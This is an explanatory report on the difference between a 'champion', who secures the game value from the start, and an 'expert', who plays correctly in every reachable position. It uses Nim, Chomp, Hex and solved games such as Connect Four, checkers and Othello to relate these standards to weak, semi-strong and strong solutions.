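# Champion and expert play: why winning a game from its opening position does not show mastery of all its positions

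## What do "champion" and "expert" mean?

"Champion" and "expert" are two standards for how well a player, human or machine, has mastered a game such as chess, Go or Nim. A champion gets the best possible result whenever play begins from the game's normal starting position. An expert plays correctly in every position that can be reached under the rules, including those that would never arise between sensible players. Zhou and Riis (2022) proposed the terms in *Impartial Games* for programs that learn a game by playing against themselves. One family of Nim boards shows the difference.

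### One heap of two and many heaps of one

Nim is a two-player game played with heaps of counters. On each turn, a player removes one or more counters from a single heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins. An example board has one heap of 2 counters and N heaps of 1.

The first player can always win here by taking both counters from the 2-heap if N is even, or one of them if N is odd. This leaves an even number of single counters. Each turn can then only remove one counter, so the first player takes the last. With N = 2, the board is 2, 1, 1. The first player takes the 2-heap, the opponent takes a single, and the first player takes the other. With N = 3, the board is 2, 1, 1, 1. The first player takes one counter from the 2-heap, leaving four singles. The players take these in turn, starting with the opponent, so the first player takes the fourth.

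On the board with N = 100, a champion can win by playing one memorised move, "take both", and then any legal moves. The champion doesn't need to know why the move works, or that it has anything to do with 100 being even.

An expert on the same board must know more than a champion, because the rules allow both players to leave the 2-heap alone for a while and take singles instead. The expert must know what to do when the 2-heap remains with k singles beside it, for any k from 0 to 100. The player to move can take one counter from the 2-heap, both counters from it, or any one of the k singles, and exactly one of these k + 2 moves wins.

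When k = 4, the position is 2, 1, 1, 1, 1. Taking both counters from the 2-heap wins, because it leaves four singles. Taking just one of them leaves five singles, and the opponent gets the last. Taking one of the singles leaves 2, 1, 1, 1, which the opponent wins by the move given above for N = 3. When k = 3, taking one counter from the 2-heap wins, taking both leaves three singles and loses, and taking one of the singles leaves 2, 1, 1, which the opponent wins. The winning move therefore changes each time a single is removed. A player who knows only to take both will make a losing move for every odd k, and winning from the starting position, however often, will not reveal this.

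Only bad play leads to these later positions. Whoever moves while the 2-heap remains can win, but taking one of the singles instead lets the opponent win. On the board of 100, each player must have made this mistake once for the 2-heap to remain with 98 singles, and five times for it to remain with 90. A champion who moves first never makes this mistake, so they never have to move with the 2-heap on the table after the opening turn.

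### The nim-sum

The odd-or-even rule is a special case of a test that works for every Nim position. Bouton (1901), in *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory*, named the game and proved the test for three heaps, then extended it to any number. The test uses the nim-sum, which is found by writing the heap sizes in binary, one under another with the units aligned, and adding each column without carrying. The digit for a column is 1 if the column has an odd number of ones and 0 if it has an even number. If the nim-sum is zero, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, the player to move can win by moving to a position whose nim-sum is zero.

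Bouton called the zero positions "safe combinations", meaning safe to leave for the other player. One of his examples is 9, 5, 12, or 1001, 0101 and 1100 in binary, where every column has either two ones or none. Every move from a zero position makes the nim-sum non-zero, because it changes only one heap and so changes at least one column from even to odd. From a non-zero position, some move always makes the nim-sum zero. To find it, the player takes the leftmost column with an odd number of ones, picks a heap that has a one there, changes that one to a zero, and sets the digits to its right so that every column comes out even. The move is legal because the leftmost changed digit goes from one to zero, which makes the heap smaller. If the opponent takes two counters from the 9 in Bouton's example, leaving 7, 5, 12, the reply is to cut the 12 down to 2. The empty table has nim-sum zero, so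 the player who keeps restoring the zero eventually empties it.

In binary, the 2-heap is 10 and each single is 01. Only the 2-heap has a 1 in the left column, so the nim-sum is never zero while the 2-heap remains, and the player to move can win. The winning move must change the 2-heap, leaving 0 there if k is even and 1 if k is odd. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) used this argument to prove that any player who always finds the winning move on such boards is in effect computing a parity, that is, whether a count is odd or even.

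This is trivial for someone who knows the rule, but anyone else faces an enormous table of positions. Each heap of size n can hold anything from 0 to n counters, so the board with 100 singles has 3 × 2¹⁰⁰ positions, about 4 × 10³⁰, if we tell heaps apart by their places. The 2-heap is intact in a third of these positions, and "take both" is the wrong answer in half of those.

### Values and optimal moves

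Both standards rest on correct play, which is exactly defined in games with no hidden information or chance. The game tree has the starting position at its root, one branch for each legal move, further branches for each reply, and a finished game at the end of every path. A position means everything that affects how play can continue. In *Semi-Strongly Solved*, a paper on certifying perfect play, Takizawa (2024) includes whose turn it is and, where the rules need them, counts of repeated positions.

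The value of a position is the result that follows when both sides play perfectly from there. Takizawa writes it as a rule that runs backwards from the end of the game:

$$V(p)=\begin{cases}\text{the result at } p, & \text{if the game is over at } p,\\ \max_{m}\,-V(p\cdot m), & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here m runs over the legal moves, p·m is the position after move m, and V is always the value for the player whose turn it is. The minus sign is needed because what is good for the opponent is bad for the player who has just moved.

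In Nim, the empty table has value −1 for the player to move, because the opponent has just taken the last counter. A single heap of 1 or 2 has value +1, because the player to move can take the whole heap and win. Two heaps of 1 have value −1. The position 2, 1 has three moves, which lead to 1, 1 (worth −1 to the opponent), to 1 (worth +1 to the opponent) and to 2 (also +1). The first is best for the player to move, so 2, 1 has value +1, which the player achieves by taking one counter from the heap of 2.

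An optimal move is one that keeps the value of the position for the player who makes it. In a lost position every legal move is optimal, because nothing can make a loss worse, so an expert may play any of them. Speed doesn't count either. A chess player who can force mate in two but instead begins a forced mate in forty has played an optimal move. Which moves are optimal also depends on the scoring. Takizawa points out that Othello scored by win, draw and loss and Othello scored by disc margin are, for this purpose, different games and may have different optimal moves.

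In a game that must end, every expert is also a champion. An expert's moves never lower the value of the position for the expert, and the opponent's moves can't lower it either, since even perfect play by the opponent only keeps it the same. The final result is therefore at least as good for the expert as the value of the starting position. A champion need not be an expert, as the 2-heap board shows.

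### The agents in question

Zhou and Riis had AlphaZero in mind, the program DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). An AlphaZero-style agent has a policy network, which takes a position and gives a probability for each move, and a value network, which estimates the result from that position as a number between −1 and +1. (In AlphaZero one neural network produces both outputs.) Before each move, the agent uses both in a tree search, running many simulations that each follow a line of play from the current position. At every step, a simulation favours moves that the policy network rates highly, that have led to good evaluations so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. The value network's estimate for the position where the simulation ends is then used to update the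 evaluations of the moves that led there. When the simulations stop, the agent chooses a move according to how often the search visited each one. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional chess program it played.

The networks start with random settings and improve through self-play. The agent plays both sides of a game, which is scored as a win, draw or loss under the rules. Training then shifts the value network's estimates towards the results that followed and the policy network's probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred. The adjusted networks play the next games. AlphaZero was given the rules but no human games to learn from. "The agent" usually means the networks and the search together, with a stated amount of search per move. The same networks can miss a move after a hundred simulations and find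 it after ten thousand, so a judgment that an agent is a champion or an expert applies only to a particular search budget.

### What Zhou and Riis proposed

Researchers usually judge such agents by average reward or by rating against other agents. Zhou and Riis wanted to supplement these scores, which don't show what an agent has learned. They distinguished how well an agent has learned to win games from the initial position from how well it has learned to make good moves in all the positions that can arise from there. A champion has fully learned the first and can "always get optimal result against any opponent" from the initial position, while an expert has fully learned the second and can play the optimal move in any position legally reachable from the initial position. Researchers who study solving games make a similar distinction between weak and strong solutions.

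Zhou and Riis worried that a champion may have learned mainly how to steer games into positions it plays well. They imagine a fighter who can choose whether each fight takes place on the savanna or in the jungle. A fighter who is superb on the savanna and hopeless in the jungle still wins every fight by always choosing the savanna. Similarly, the opening move on the 2-heap board removes the only heap that could pose a problem. They trained an agent on a board of this kind, and it quickly became a champion without becoming an expert.

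The phrase "by legal play" means that an expert must handle any position that some legal game, however foolish, could reach. This covers a composed chess problem with a bizarre but reachable arrangement of pieces, though not a position that no sequence of legal moves could produce. Zhou and Riis observe that AlphaZero's makers never set it that task. The makers set it to win games, and so judged it by the champion's standard.

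Nim suits the comparison because anyone can work out the correct moves for any position. *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), Queen Mary University of London's announcement of the paper's publication in *Machine Learning*, explains that such a simple game is worth studying because an agent's play can be compared with perfect play in every position, whereas nobody has the complete answers for full-size chess or Go.

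### Must a champion punish mistakes?

The definition of an expert is exact, but the definition of a champion is ambiguous, because "optimal result against any opponent" can mean at least two things. It may mean that the champion never does worse than the value of the starting position, or that the champion also takes full advantage of an opponent's mistakes.

The two readings agree if the starting position is a win for the champion, since a player who always wins can't do better. They differ when the start is a draw or a loss. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, which Silver and colleagues mention as the common belief. Suppose a player draws every game of chess, even against beginners who give away their queen. That player is a champion on the first reading, if chess is indeed a draw, but not on the second.

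The second player in Nim is a smaller example. With 2 and 100 singles on the table, the second player has a lost game, so under the first reading a champion in that seat doesn't need to know any moves. Suppose the first player then errs by taking a single. The second player now faces 2 and 99 singles and can win by taking one counter from the 2-heap. The stricter reading, under which a champion must punish mistakes, therefore requires memorising one more move. One is enough because only singles remain after that reply. An expert still has to be right for all 101 values of k.

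Later work is explicit about which standard it uses. Riis defines a "weak mastery" of Nim, close to being a champion, which requires a player to beat every opponent only if that player can force a win from the starting position. Takizawa describes a stricter standard, between a weak and a strong solution, under which a perfect player "cannot miss wins" however strangely the opponent plays.

Taken literally, Zhou and Riis's wording would go further and require the best result that anyone could get against each opponent. In some games no player can do that. Take the Nim position 2, 2, which is lost for the player to move. One opponent answers correctly if the player takes a whole heap but blunders if the player takes a single counter. Another has the opposite weakness. Each can be beaten, but no opening move beats both, and the player can't tell at the first turn which opponent they are facing.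 The sensible meaning of "champion" is therefore the first one, a player who guarantees at least the value of the starting position, and this report uses the word that way, treating the punishment of every mistake as an extra demand.

### Match strength

Tournaments and rating lists measure match strength, which is how well an agent scores against a given set of opponents. People usually state it as an Elo rating, a number calculated from game results so that the gap between two ratings predicts the score between the two players. Silver and colleagues reported AlphaZero's success as match strength. In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, with a minute for each move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

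That is strong evidence that AlphaZero played better chess than this version of Stockfish under these conditions. But a champion's guarantee covers every possible opponent, including those nobody has built, and an unbeaten record against one program can't establish it. Silver and colleagues also played 100-game matches from each of the twelve most popular human openings. AlphaZero won these convincingly too, which they took to suggest that it had "mastered a wide spectrum of chess play". These matches widen the range of positions tested, which is a step toward showing expertise. But each began from an opening that people choose because it is sound, and the measure was still the score against Stockfish, which would not reveal a wrong move that Stockfish failed to exploit.

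Match strength guarantees less than being a champion does, and the two can rank players differently. Suppose perfect play in chess leads to a draw. Then a player who draws with everybody is a champion, while a strong club player who loses to grandmasters is not. Yet against a room of beginners, the champion would score 50% and the club player would score far better.

Zhou and Riis's own experiments blur this distinction a little. They tracked an agent's progress towards being a champion at Nim by giving it an Elo rating from games against earlier versions of itself, and they took rising ratings as a sign that it was becoming a champion "within its self-play ecosystem". Those earlier versions come out of the same training and may well share the agent's mistakes, so the rating measures match strength only against them, and a rise shows that the agent has improved on its own past.

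## How do the two notions relate to weak and strong solutions of a game?

Only a proof can establish a champion's guarantee, because no run of match results is enough. Researchers call proving such results "solving" a game. Allis (1994) defined three levels of solution in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*. Van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) adopted his terms in their survey *Games Solved: Now and in the Future*, and they are now standard. Roughly, a champion plays as a weak solution prescribes, and an expert plays as a strong solution prescribes.

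### Ultra-weak, weak and strong

An ultra-weak solution establishes the value of the starting position but need not include a way to achieve it. The usual example is Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Hex can't end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if moving second. Both players would then win, which is impossible. So the first player must have a winning strategy, but this proof doesn't provide one.

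A weak solution includes a strategy for each player that secures at least the value of the starting position when play begins there. Go-Moku, a game of making five in a row, has been weakly solved, and a program that moves first can win against any defence.

A strong solution gives a strategy for every legal position. In *Solution Methods for Two Player Games*, Müller (2023) gives the example of Awari, a game of sowing and capturing stones. In 2002, John Romein and Henri Bal computed the value and best move for all 889,063,398,406 reachable positions, and found that the starting position is a draw.

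Hex shows all three levels on boards of different sizes. According to Müller, researchers have strong solutions for boards up to 6 × 6 and a winning strategy that opens in the centre of the 10 × 10 board. For much larger boards they have only the argument above.

Every strong solution contains a weak one, and every weak solution contains an ultra-weak one. To get the ultra-weak solution from a weak one, Allis suggests letting the solving program play both sides of one game, because the result is the value of the opening position.

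Allis also required "reasonable resources" for the weak and strong levels, meaning something like a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes per move. Otherwise a short program that searches the whole game tree would count as a weak solution of chess, although no computer could finish the search.

### A solution is a proof, and a player is not

In the lecture slides *Two-player games*, Hsu (2015) describes a weak solution as a strategy that achieves the value "against any opponent". Zhou and Riis later used almost the same wording for a champion. Most researchers mean a weak solution when they call a game solved. Allis counted a weakly solved game as solved because the solving program would never lose a match in which it played each side equally often. He admitted that such a program might show no skill on the losing side.

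The correspondence is loose because a solution includes a proof. A player can make the right moves without one, and a chess program might already be a champion even though nobody can prove it. Müller explains that proving is much harder than playing because a player's search can concentrate on a few plausible moves for each side, while a solver must account for every move by the losing side, even bad ones. The solver therefore has to deal with a huge number of positions that would almost never occur in a game.

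A single error in a reachable position shows that an agent is not an expert. Finding no errors does not prove that it is one, because the testers may have missed the positions where it errs. Proving that an agent is an expert requires an exact solver that covers every reachable position, or a mathematical rule such as the nim-sum.

### Which positions a strategy has to cover

A strategy σ is a rule that picks a move for one player. Let p₀ be the starting position, and let Reach(σ) be the set of positions that can arise when that player follows σ and the opponent plays any legal moves. We build this set by starting with p₀ and repeatedly adding the positions that can come next. If the opponent is to move, we add the result of every legal move. If σ's player is to move, we add only the result of the move σ picks.

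Now let u(p) be the value of position p for σ's player, whoever's turn it is. In a game that must end, σ plays as a champion exactly when

$$u(p)\ \ge\ u(p_0)\quad\text{for every } p \text{ in Reach}(\sigma).$$

If some position in Reach(σ) had a lower value than the starting position, an opponent could steer the game there, play perfectly and hold σ's player to less than the starting value. If no position in Reach(σ) has a lower value, σ's player always gets at least the starting value, because every game played with σ ends at a position in Reach(σ).

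The expert's condition is that every move keeps the current value:

$$u(p\cdot\sigma(p))\ =\ u(p)\quad\text{for every reachable } p \text{ where } \sigma\text{'s player is to move.}$$

The two conditions differ in two ways. First, a champion only has to keep u from falling below a floor, so when the opponent makes a mistake and u rises, the champion may give up the gain. For example, tic-tac-toe is a draw with best play, but if the first player takes the centre and the second replies on the middle of an edge, the first player can force a win. A champion may miss this win and settle for a draw. Allis says explicitly that a weak solution of tic-tac-toe requires no more than a draw here.

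Second, the champion condition does not restrict moves outside Reach(σ). The Nim board with a heap of 2 and 100 singles has 203 arrangements, treating equal heaps as interchangeable and ignoring whose turn it is. A first player who opens by taking the whole 2-heap can meet only 102 of them, the start and every number of singles from 100 down to 0. The other 101 include every position after the opening move that still has the 2-heap.

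### Semi-strong solutions

A player might know how to punish every mistake by the opponent but not how to play positions that only the player's own mistakes could produce. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello Is Solved*, proposed the name "semi-strong" for a solution at this level and left it for future work. The later paper, *Semi-Strongly Solved*, supplied a definition and a method.

Many positions have several optimal moves, and the positions that can arise later depend on which one the player chooses. Takizawa's definition therefore uses a tie-breaking rule, fixed in advance, that picks a single optimal move m\*(p) in each position. In the Connect Four experiment, the rule picks the optimal move in the column nearest the centre, or the one on the left if two are equally near.

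Suppose one player always plays m\* while the other can play any move. If the first player is bound to m\*, the positions that can arise form a region R₁, which is Reach(m\*) for the first player. If the second player is bound instead, the positions that can arise form a region R₂. The certified region R is the union of R₁ and R₂. A game is semi-strongly solved when the value of every position in R has been proved, along with the move m\*(p) at every position p where the bound player is to move.

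A semi-strong player has to meet the expert's condition, but only inside Reach(σ). On the Nim board, R contains just two positions with the 2-heap intact, the start and the position with 99 singles that arises when a free first player wrongly takes a single. The 99 positions with the 2-heap intact and fewer singles arise only after both players have made a mistake, so they lie outside R, but a strong solution must cover them too.

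Takizawa proves that semi-strong solutions lie between weak and strong ones. A strong solution provides a semi-strong one. Every position in R is reachable by legal play, so a strong solution already contains its value, along with the values of all positions one move later. Comparing those later values identifies the optimal moves, and the tie-breaking rule picks one.

A semi-strong solution is also a weak solution. If the first player follows m\*, every legal reply leads to another position in R₁, so the first player always has a proved optimal move. The first player therefore finishes with at least the starting value, for the same reason that every expert is a champion. The same argument with R₂ covers the second player.

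Neither step can be reversed. A champion who doesn't know the reply to 2 and 99 singles has a weak solution of the Nim board but not a semi-strong one. A player who knows that reply but nothing about 98 singles has a semi-strong solution but not a strong one.

The tie-breaking rule matters when testing a game-playing agent with R. If the agent chooses a different but equally good opening move, its games leave R₁ at once, even though it has made no mistake. To find out whether the agent punishes errors, a tester has to examine the agent's own Reach(σ). R can replace Reach(σ) only if the agent breaks ties in the same way.

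### The parallel with equilibrium in economics

Economists make a similar distinction between two kinds of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Suppose a firm threatens a ruinous price war if a rival enters its market, and the rival stays out. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither firm can do better by changing its plan alone. But the threat is empty, because if the rival did enter, the firm would do better to share the market than to start a price war.

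A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out because the players' strategies must form an equilibrium from every position onward, including positions the strategies would never lead to. The firm's plan fails because fighting is a bad choice once the rival has entered.

In a finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy guarantees the value of the starting position, as a champion's does, exactly when it belongs to some Nash equilibrium. A strategy makes an optimal move in every position, as an expert's does, exactly when it belongs to a subgame-perfect equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium strategy may fail to punish the opponent's errors and may make senseless moves after the player's own.

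In the price war, the bad plan affects what happens because it keeps the rival out. But in a two-player game of pure conflict, all Nash equilibria have the same value, as Müller notes, so bad play off the path can't change the result between two players in equilibrium. A search for an equilibrium therefore gives no reason to correct the bad play.

Poker researchers measure how far a strategy falls short of the champion's standard by calculating its exploitability, the amount it would lose on average to an opponent who knew it completely. Müller describes how Michael Bowling and colleagues used this measure in 2015 to call two-player limit Texas hold'em "essentially solved". Their strategy came so close to equilibrium that someone who played against it for a lifetime could not distinguish it from a perfect one with 95% confidence. But exploitability is calculated from the start of the game,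 so even a value of zero would establish only the champion's guarantee.

### How many positions each level takes

Takizawa measured the three levels on standard Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid of 7 columns and 6 rows and try to line up four, and on Othello with a 6 × 6 board instead of the usual 8 × 8.

| | Connect Four, 7 × 6 | Othello, 6 × 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions expanded in the weak proof | 96,450,672 | 1,339,211,721 |
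| Positions in R | 342,134,570 | 97,252,321 |
| Further positions needed to verify R | 157,309,404 | 42,889,981,900 |
| Positions reachable by legal play | 4,531,985,219,092 | more than 4,473,922,545,824 |
| Scoring | win, draw or loss | margin of discs |
| Mirror images and rotations | counted separately | counted once |
| Finished games | included | excluded |

The two columns follow different counting rules, so only figures within the same column can be safely compared. For Othello, Takizawa also merged positions that differ only by swapping the colours and the player to move, and left out positions where the player has to pass. The reachable total for Othello is a lower bound because the count stopped at 25 discs on the 36-square board, when storage ran out. The last layer counted held 2.4 trillion positions. Takizawa mentions a 2014 report of a strong solution for this board, but its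 makers published no data that others could check.

The first two moves of Connect Four show where the differences come from. There are 49 positions with two discs. The first player wins by opening in the centre, so the weak proof needs only the 7 positions that can follow that opening. R also needs one good reply by the second player to each of the seven possible openings. One of the resulting 7 positions is already counted, so R has 13. By the end of the game, R contains about one in 13,000 of the reachable positions.

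Allis's warning about the losing side applies fully to Connect Four. The second player loses against perfect play, so the weak proof doesn't help that player choose moves.

In Othello, R is smaller than the weak proof, even though a semi-strong solution is the stronger result, because R contains only the positions a perfect player needs to look up during a game. The weak proof also contains the positions that a search had to examine to rule out alternatives. Verifying R means searching about 43 billion positions in total, 32 times as many as the weak proof. In Connect Four the factor is only about 5, partly because Takizawa used known values to search the best move first every time.

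Strong solutions take much more computation than the others, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose every position has b legal moves and every game lasts d moves, so that there are b^d possible games. Proving that a player can secure some result requires considering only one move at each of that player's turns, together with every reply by the opponent. The number of lines multiplies by b only on every second move, which gives about b^(d/2) lines. A semi-strong solution needs a new proof of this kind at each point where the opponent might make a mistake, and Takizawa shows that this multiplies the work by a factor of about d at most. A strong solution must consider every move by both players, which gives the full b^d in this simplified count. In real games, many lines lead to the same position, so the totals are smaller.

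The full count for Connect Four is possible because the game is small and must end within 42 moves. James Allen and Victor Allis solved it independently in 1988. John Tromp later stored the values of all positions with eight discs. A computer could solve any later position from these in seconds, so the game was already strongly solved in practice. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, then built a table that covers every reachable position.

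Böck's program starts with the empty board and generates every position with one disc, then two, and so on, without continuing any game that somebody has already won. Then it works backwards from the full board to find the result of each position. A position is a win for the player to move if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, a draw if no move does that but some move leads to a draw, and a loss otherwise. The program handles whole sets of positions at once, using compact graphs called binary decision diagrams. It took 47 hours on a single processor core, and the finished table takes up 89.6 gigabytes, or about one byte for every fifty positions.

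Van den Herik and colleagues concluded that decision complexity, meaning how hard it is to choose correct moves, matters more in solving a game than the number of positions. A good rule can also replace an enormous table of positions. For example, Nim is strongly solved for heaps of any size because the nim-sum gives a winning move wherever one exists.

### Checkers and full-size Othello

Some games larger than Connect Four also have strong solutions. Müller lists Pentago, a game of lining up five marbles, which Geoffrey Irving solved in 2014 by using a supercomputer to analyze about 3 × 10¹⁵ positions. Checkers and full-size Othello are far larger, and researchers have so far solved them only weakly. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that checkers on the 8 × 8 board is a draw, after computations that began in 1989. For the proof, they examined about 10¹⁴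 of the game's roughly 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, or about one in five million.

The team built a database that records whether each of the roughly 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer is a win, a draw or a loss. They also searched from the opening position for lines of play that lead into this database. The resulting program can therefore look up the value of any position with ten pieces or fewer, but with more pieces on the board it has a guarantee only along the lines its own strategy allows.

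One opening shows how the proof saves work. Black moves first and can play 09-13 (the numbers are squares on the board). White's reply 22-17 leads to a draw. For White's six other replies, Schaeffer and colleagues established only that Black gets at least a draw. Some of these replies may be blunders that would let Black win, but that would not change the value of 09-13, since White can always choose 22-17. The researchers acknowledge that the proof may not show how to win after an opponent makes a losing mistake.

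The weak solution of checkers doesn't cover the games that serious players play. Tournament organisers consider the standard start boring, so they draw the first three moves at random. There are roughly 300 such openings, and the proof required solving only 19 of them. When the University of Alberta team announced the result in April 2007, they planned to continue until they had solved all the three-move openings. Until then, a program could be a champion at checkers and still lose a tournament game because the random opening had put it in a position it would never have chosen.

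Takizawa then proved that ordinary 8 × 8 Othello is a draw as well. Othello has an estimated 10²⁸ positions. Takizawa listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, counting symmetrical ones once, and used a strong Othello program called Edax to predict their results. Of these, 2,587 were enough to settle the starting position if the predictions for them were right. To check those predictions, Takizawa used Edax to solve about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which required searching about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, and found that all 2,587 were correct.

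The finished player uses the stored results until 36 squares are empty and then uses Edax to calculate the rest. It never loses from the opening position. Takizawa calls this "just above the criteria" for a weak solution, because some of the later calculations are still very long, and does not guarantee that the player will take advantage of an opponent's blunder. In this report's terms, the player is a champion, but nobody has shown that it is an expert.

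The computation also revealed a weakness in Edax. Much of the effort went into positions where one side was clearly ahead, and some of these took surprisingly long to solve. Takizawa suspects that Edax makes systematic errors when it estimates positions that are unlikely to come up in real games. Its developers built and tuned it to win games, and its estimates seem least reliable in positions it would rarely reach by playing to win. Edax could still solve these positions because it searched them to the end of the game.

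### What a strong solution leaves out

A strong solution may not include everything useful to a player. Böck's table shows whether a position is won, drawn or lost, but not how long the win will take. Böck adds a separate search to find the fastest win, which confirms that the first player can win Connect Four on the 41st move of the game. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) uses a different Connect Four solver and calls it a "strong" oracle because the solver also gives the distance to the end of the game. A solution can be strong in Allis's sense without giving this distance.

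Connect Four players don't need to know the distance to a win, because the board fills up and anyone who keeps a won position won must eventually win. In checkers, pieces can move back and forth, so a player could keep moving between winning positions and only draw by repetition. The checkers database doesn't record distances either, and at least one of its positions needs 279 moves, counting both sides, to force the win. A player who relies on it must search for moves that make progress as well as avoid mistakes, or else treat the history of repeated positions as part of the position.

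Distance doesn't help a player choose between two moves that both lead to a draw. Suppose all ten of the opponent's replies keep the draw after the first move, but only one does after the second. A strong solution gives both moves the same value, and an expert may play either. The moves are equal against a perfect opponent, but the second is likely to win more often against a human.

Nine Men's Morris, in which players form rows of three to remove each other's pieces, is a drawn game, so a strong solution leaves a player with many drawing moves and no reason to prefer one of them. Earlier programs chose between such moves with rules of thumb or by learning from games as they played. Gévay and Danner (2014), in *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men’s Morris*, built the choice into the backward calculation by using more values than win, draw and loss. Their program is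 more likely to beat a fallible opponent than a program that picks at random among the optimal moves.

An "ultra-strong" solution identifies the drawing move that best tests the opponent. Unlike the other levels of solution, it can't be judged from the rules of the game alone, because the best test depends on the mistakes a particular opponent tends to make. Two experts can therefore agree on the value of every position and still get very different results against the same club player.

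## When can a player be a champion without being an expert?

A champion can ignore any position that the champion's own moves prevent. Depending on the game, that can be nearly every position or none that matters. Chomp has boards of both kinds.

### Chomp on a square board

In Chomp, two players share a rectangular bar of chocolate whose top-left square is poisoned. On each turn, a player eats one remaining square, together with every other remaining square that is no higher and no further left than it. Whoever eats the poisoned square loses. The mathematician David Gale introduced the game in 1974.

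The first player can win on any square bar with more than one square. They open by eating the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves only the top row and the left column, an L with two equal arms and the poison at its corner. Any move except eating the poison now shortens only one arm, so whenever the opponent shortens one, the first player can cut the other to match. Eventually both arms are gone and the opponent must eat the poison.

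On a 10 × 10 bar, each arm starts with nine squares. The number of decisions this strategy calls for is easy to work out (the count is a fresh calculation, not a published figure). After the opening, the first player only ever moves when the arms are unequal. Each arm can have any length from 0 to 9, which gives 100 pairs of lengths, and 10 of these pairs are equal. The opponent can bring about all of the other 90. With the opening move, the total is

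$$1 + (10^2 - 10) = 91.$$

The rules allow far more positions than this. The edge of the uneaten chocolate is always a path of 20 steps, 10 across and 10 up, so the number of possible shapes is

$$\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756,$$

including the empty bar. The champion needs a correct move in about one in 2,000 of them. On a 19 × 19 bar, the same calculation gives 343 decisions and about 35 billion shapes.

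Every champion who moves first on the 10 × 10 bar must play the same way. Padhi (2026), in *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*, solved a large range of Chomp boards by computer and found that every square bar up to 19 × 19 has only one winning opening. That opening leaves an L, and from then on the only winning move is to make its arms equal. Every such champion therefore makes the same move in each of 91 positions and can be wrong about all the others.

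For example, suppose the first player opens by eating all of the bottom row except its leftmost square, and the opponent then eats that square. Both moves are mistakes, and they leave the first player facing a full bar of 9 rows and 10 columns. Eating the square diagonally next to the poison no longer works, because it leaves arms of 8 and 9 squares, which the opponent can make equal. According to Padhi, exactly two moves win: the square in row 7, column 8, and the one in row 9, column 5. An expert at the 10 × 10 game must know one of them. The difference matters in practice. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained agents that played square bars correctly but failed on 9 × 10 and 10 × 11 bars.

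### What is known about other bars

In Chomp, the first player can win on every bar larger than one square. Suppose the first player opens by eating only the bottom-right square. Either this wins, or the opponent has a winning reply. That reply eats a block that would have included the bottom-right square anyway, so the first player could have opened with it and left the same position. This argument, called strategy stealing, proves that a winning opening exists without identifying it. *Combinatorial Game Complexity* (2015) observes that it is trivial to determine who wins Chomp, but apparently difficult to say how they can do it.

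Two-row bars are easy. The first player eats the bottom-right square and afterwards always leaves the lower row one square shorter than the upper.

With three rows there is no such rule, and a player has to calculate which opening square wins. It is in the second row for widths 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 11, and in the third row for widths 2, 5, 7, 9 and 12. Each three-row bar has exactly one winning opening. Gale reported this for widths up to 100, and Sheiner (2026) proved it for every width in *Unique Winning Opening Move in Three-Row Chomp*, checking the proof with the proof assistant Lean. Gale also asked whether it was true of all bars, but the 8 × 10 bar has two winning openings.

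Garg (2026), in *Structural Results for 4 x n Chomp*, listed all 961,619,972 lost four-row positions with rows of up to 3,000 squares and found statistical regularities but no general formula. On larger bars, Padhi, working with Anthropic's model Claude, found a simple rule for one family of lost positions that held for five widths in a row but failed at the sixth. The same project classified about 29 billion positions as won or lost in a search that found three winning openings on the 10 × 42 bar, the first bar known to have more than two. Finding the winning openings of the 1001 × 1003 bar is not yet feasible.

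On most bars, the only known way to find a champion's opening is to work out the value of a huge number of positions, most of which the champion will never meet. A champion needs much less knowledge than an expert, but searching for one has so far involved much of the work of building an expert.

### Hex from an empty board and Hex from anywhere

Around 1950, John Nash proved that the first player can win at Hex. His proof also uses strategy stealing, so it doesn't show what the winning moves are either.

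On small Hex boards, people can say what the winning moves are. *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards* (Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza, 2026) describes the 3 × 3 case, where the first player tries to connect left to right and opens in the centre. The centre cell touches two cells in the left column and two in the right. If the opponent takes one cell of either pair, the first player takes the other. This pairing strategy needs only an opening move and two pairs. With a small head start, people can also describe how to win on much larger boards. *On 3-terminal positions in Hex* (2025) describes explicit winning strategies on the 11 × 11 board for a player who begins with two stones instead of one.

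Stefan Reisch proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from an arbitrary Hex position, including one in the middle of a game, on boards of any size, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, however long it takes. A problem in this class is complete if a computer can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it, so a fast method for all Hex positions would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

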